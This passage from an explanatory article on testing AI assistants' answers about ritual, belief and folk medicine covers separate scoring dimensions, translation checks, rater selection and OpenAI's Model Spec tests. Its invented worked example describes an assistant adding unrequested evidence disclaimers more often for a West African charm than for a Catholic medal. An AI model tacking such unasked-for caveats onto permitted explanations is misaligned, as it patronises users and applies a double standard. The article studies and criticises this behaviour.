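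They should then give each conversation four separate scores, because in an average, an accurate account of a ritual could make up for a missing warning.

| Score | What raters decide | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and any verdict are right | People who know the research |
| Fidelity to the practice | Whether practitioners would recognise the account | Practitioners from several families or regions |
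| Respect | Whether the answer is condescending or stereotyped | Ordinary members of the community, including sceptics |
| Safety | Whether the answer gives the necessary warnings at the right time | Clinicians, or child protection workers for accusations of witchcraft |

*HerHealthEval* (2026), a test of how models understand women's health questions, found that good overall accuracy or consistency could hide much worse handling of uncertainty and safety, which is a reason to keep the scores separate. *CLINIC* (2025), which covers health questions in 15 languages, measures consistency by how similar the answers are. This is useful for finding large differences, but it can miss opposite advice given in similar words, such as "you can take this with warfarin" and "you can't take this with warfarin."

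### Checking the translations

Small translation errors can change the results. Medical experts gave the machine translations in *HealMed* average ratings above 4.7 out of 5 and changed fewer than 5% of the words. Yet those corrections raised or lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That is about as large as the gap between languages in the best models, so a tester who relied on machine translation might report a difference caused by translation errors.

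Researchers often check a translation by translating it back into the original language. This catches some errors, but it may miss others when the same model translates in both directions, as in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, because the model may reverse its own mistakes.

Back-translation can also hide some errors. A Hausa question in Gabriel and colleagues' test used the Yoruba word *agbo* for a herbal remedy for sickle cell disease. A translator who knew the word would put it into sensible English, and nobody would notice that a Hausa speaker might not use it. Several models seemed to have trouble with the word, so their answers to that question aren't much evidence of their medical judgement. Words for belief need the same care, because the Yoruba verbs for knowing and believing don't match the English ones.

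A better check is to ask a speaker who hasn't seen the original what the user wants and whether anyone would write the translated question that way. A natural question may contain foreign words. OpenAI included Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in IndQA because so many people mix languages, and a Korean adoptee in Minnesota might well use the word *jesa* in an English sentence.

### Who should rate the answers

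Raters need different qualifications for different scores. A priest may know whether an account of a funeral is accurate, but it may take a doctor to judge whether a herb damages the kidneys. To score respect, testers should recruit people of different ages, regions and degrees of belief, because a panel of only ritual specialists would represent those with the most authority in the community.

Models can't replace these people. Bui and colleagues had 11 models answer their survey while playing professionals from the three countries. When playing medical professionals, the models chose the same answer in every language 84% of the time, compared with 54% for real medical professionals.

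When raters disagree, testers need to find out why before they average the scores. Gabriel and colleagues' two raters agreed well on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.70) but poorly on whether they were harmful (kappa 0.22). Nearly all the disagreements concerned garbled or evasive Hausa replies to a medical emergency. One rater considered a reply harmful if it failed to tell the person to get help, while the other considered it harmful only if it contained dangerous advice.

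Both definitions are reasonable, and the choice between them had a large effect. The first rater originally scored 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful. That figure fell to 25% after the team decided to count garbled answers as harmful only in an emergency. Testers could avoid the problem by scoring dangerous advice and missing warnings separately.

Other disagreements are about values, and a clearer definition won't remove them. One Ghanaian may find a note about evidence patronising, while her brother wants one. In a study of questions that involve values, OpenAI had participants rank answers and rate six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), with the option to add their own criteria. A similar method could show whether people object to the note itself or only to its wording. Testers should report the spread of ratings, since an average near zero could mean that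 raters are indifferent or that they strongly disagree with each other.

Raters with similar backgrounds can easily agree because they share the same blind spot. The six people who checked the judge in the conversion experiment agreed almost perfectly, but they came from the research group. Testers should therefore say who their raters were.

### An invented example

In this invented example, testers write 200 matched pairs of requests in English. In each pair, one user asks the assistant to explain a West African charm and the other asks it to explain a Catholic medal. Neither asks whether the object works. The testers count how often the assistant adds a disclaimer about the lack of evidence.

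| | Disclaimer for the medal | No disclaimer for the medal |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclaimer for the charm** | 50 pairs | 60 pairs |
| **No disclaimer for the charm** | 20 pairs | 70 pairs |

The assistant adds a disclaimer for the charm in 110 pairs (55%) and for the medal in 70 (35%), a gap of 20 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Uzor and colleagues also used, checks whether chance could explain such a gap. It uses only the 80 pairs in which the assistant treated the two objects differently, leaving out the 120 in which it treated them alike. If the assistant had no tendency to favour either object, about 40 of those 80 pairs should have a disclaimer only for the charm and about 40 only for the medal, but the actual numbers were 60 for the charm and 20 for the medal.

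Without continuity correction, the test statistic is (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20. If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about eight times in a million. Uzor and colleagues applied a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious. It would give 19.0 here and lead to the same conclusion.

The statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap. It would also be 20 if the testers had found the same 60 to 20 split in 2,000 pairs, but the gap would then be only 2 points. For the original 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 12 to 28 points, so the gap is probably large enough for users to notice.

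The result is strong evidence that the assistant adds disclaimers to the charm more often in requests like these, but it doesn't show why. The assistant may have absorbed a double standard from its training text, but the charm requests might also give a stronger impression that the user expects protection. The testers could rewrite the requests to remove that difference and see whether the gap remains.

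The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers wrote ten different pairs and reworded each one 20 times, they have much less evidence than 200 independent pairs would give. They should work out the gap for each of the ten and count how many of the gaps are in the same direction. If all the pairs involve one charm and one medal, the result may not apply to any other practice.

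A gap of 20 points doesn't show how many disclaimers the answers should have. The developer could close it by adding disclaimers to answers about the medal, but that would make the assistant more annoying as well as fairer. Removing most of the disclaimers from both sets of answers would be better, since nobody in the example asked whether the objects work.

Finally, this example doesn't show how the assistant behaves in other languages. Suppose the testers repeat it in Igbo and find a gap of 8 points that is not statistically significant. They can't conclude that the assistant is fairer in Igbo, because the gap could be smaller by chance. They would have to test whether the two gaps differ, which usually takes many more pairs.

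### OpenAI's tests of its own rules

Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using a short scoring guide for that conversation, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The announcement doesn't mention comparisons between languages or any cases about ancestor rites, divination or folk remedies. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the rules, so it can't cover any subject in much detail. Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view" and say its conversations are simple, everyday ones without trick questions. They published it in March 2026, so the scores predate the version of the Model Spec OpenAI released in October.

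Adding more conversations of the same kind would still not reveal a double standard, because the grader scores each reply separately. It might reasonably pass an explanation of the charm with a brief disclaimer and an explanation of the medal without one. OpenAI could add matched pairs and have the grader compare the two replies in each pair. If the grader has little information about a practice, people from the community would still have to check its scores.
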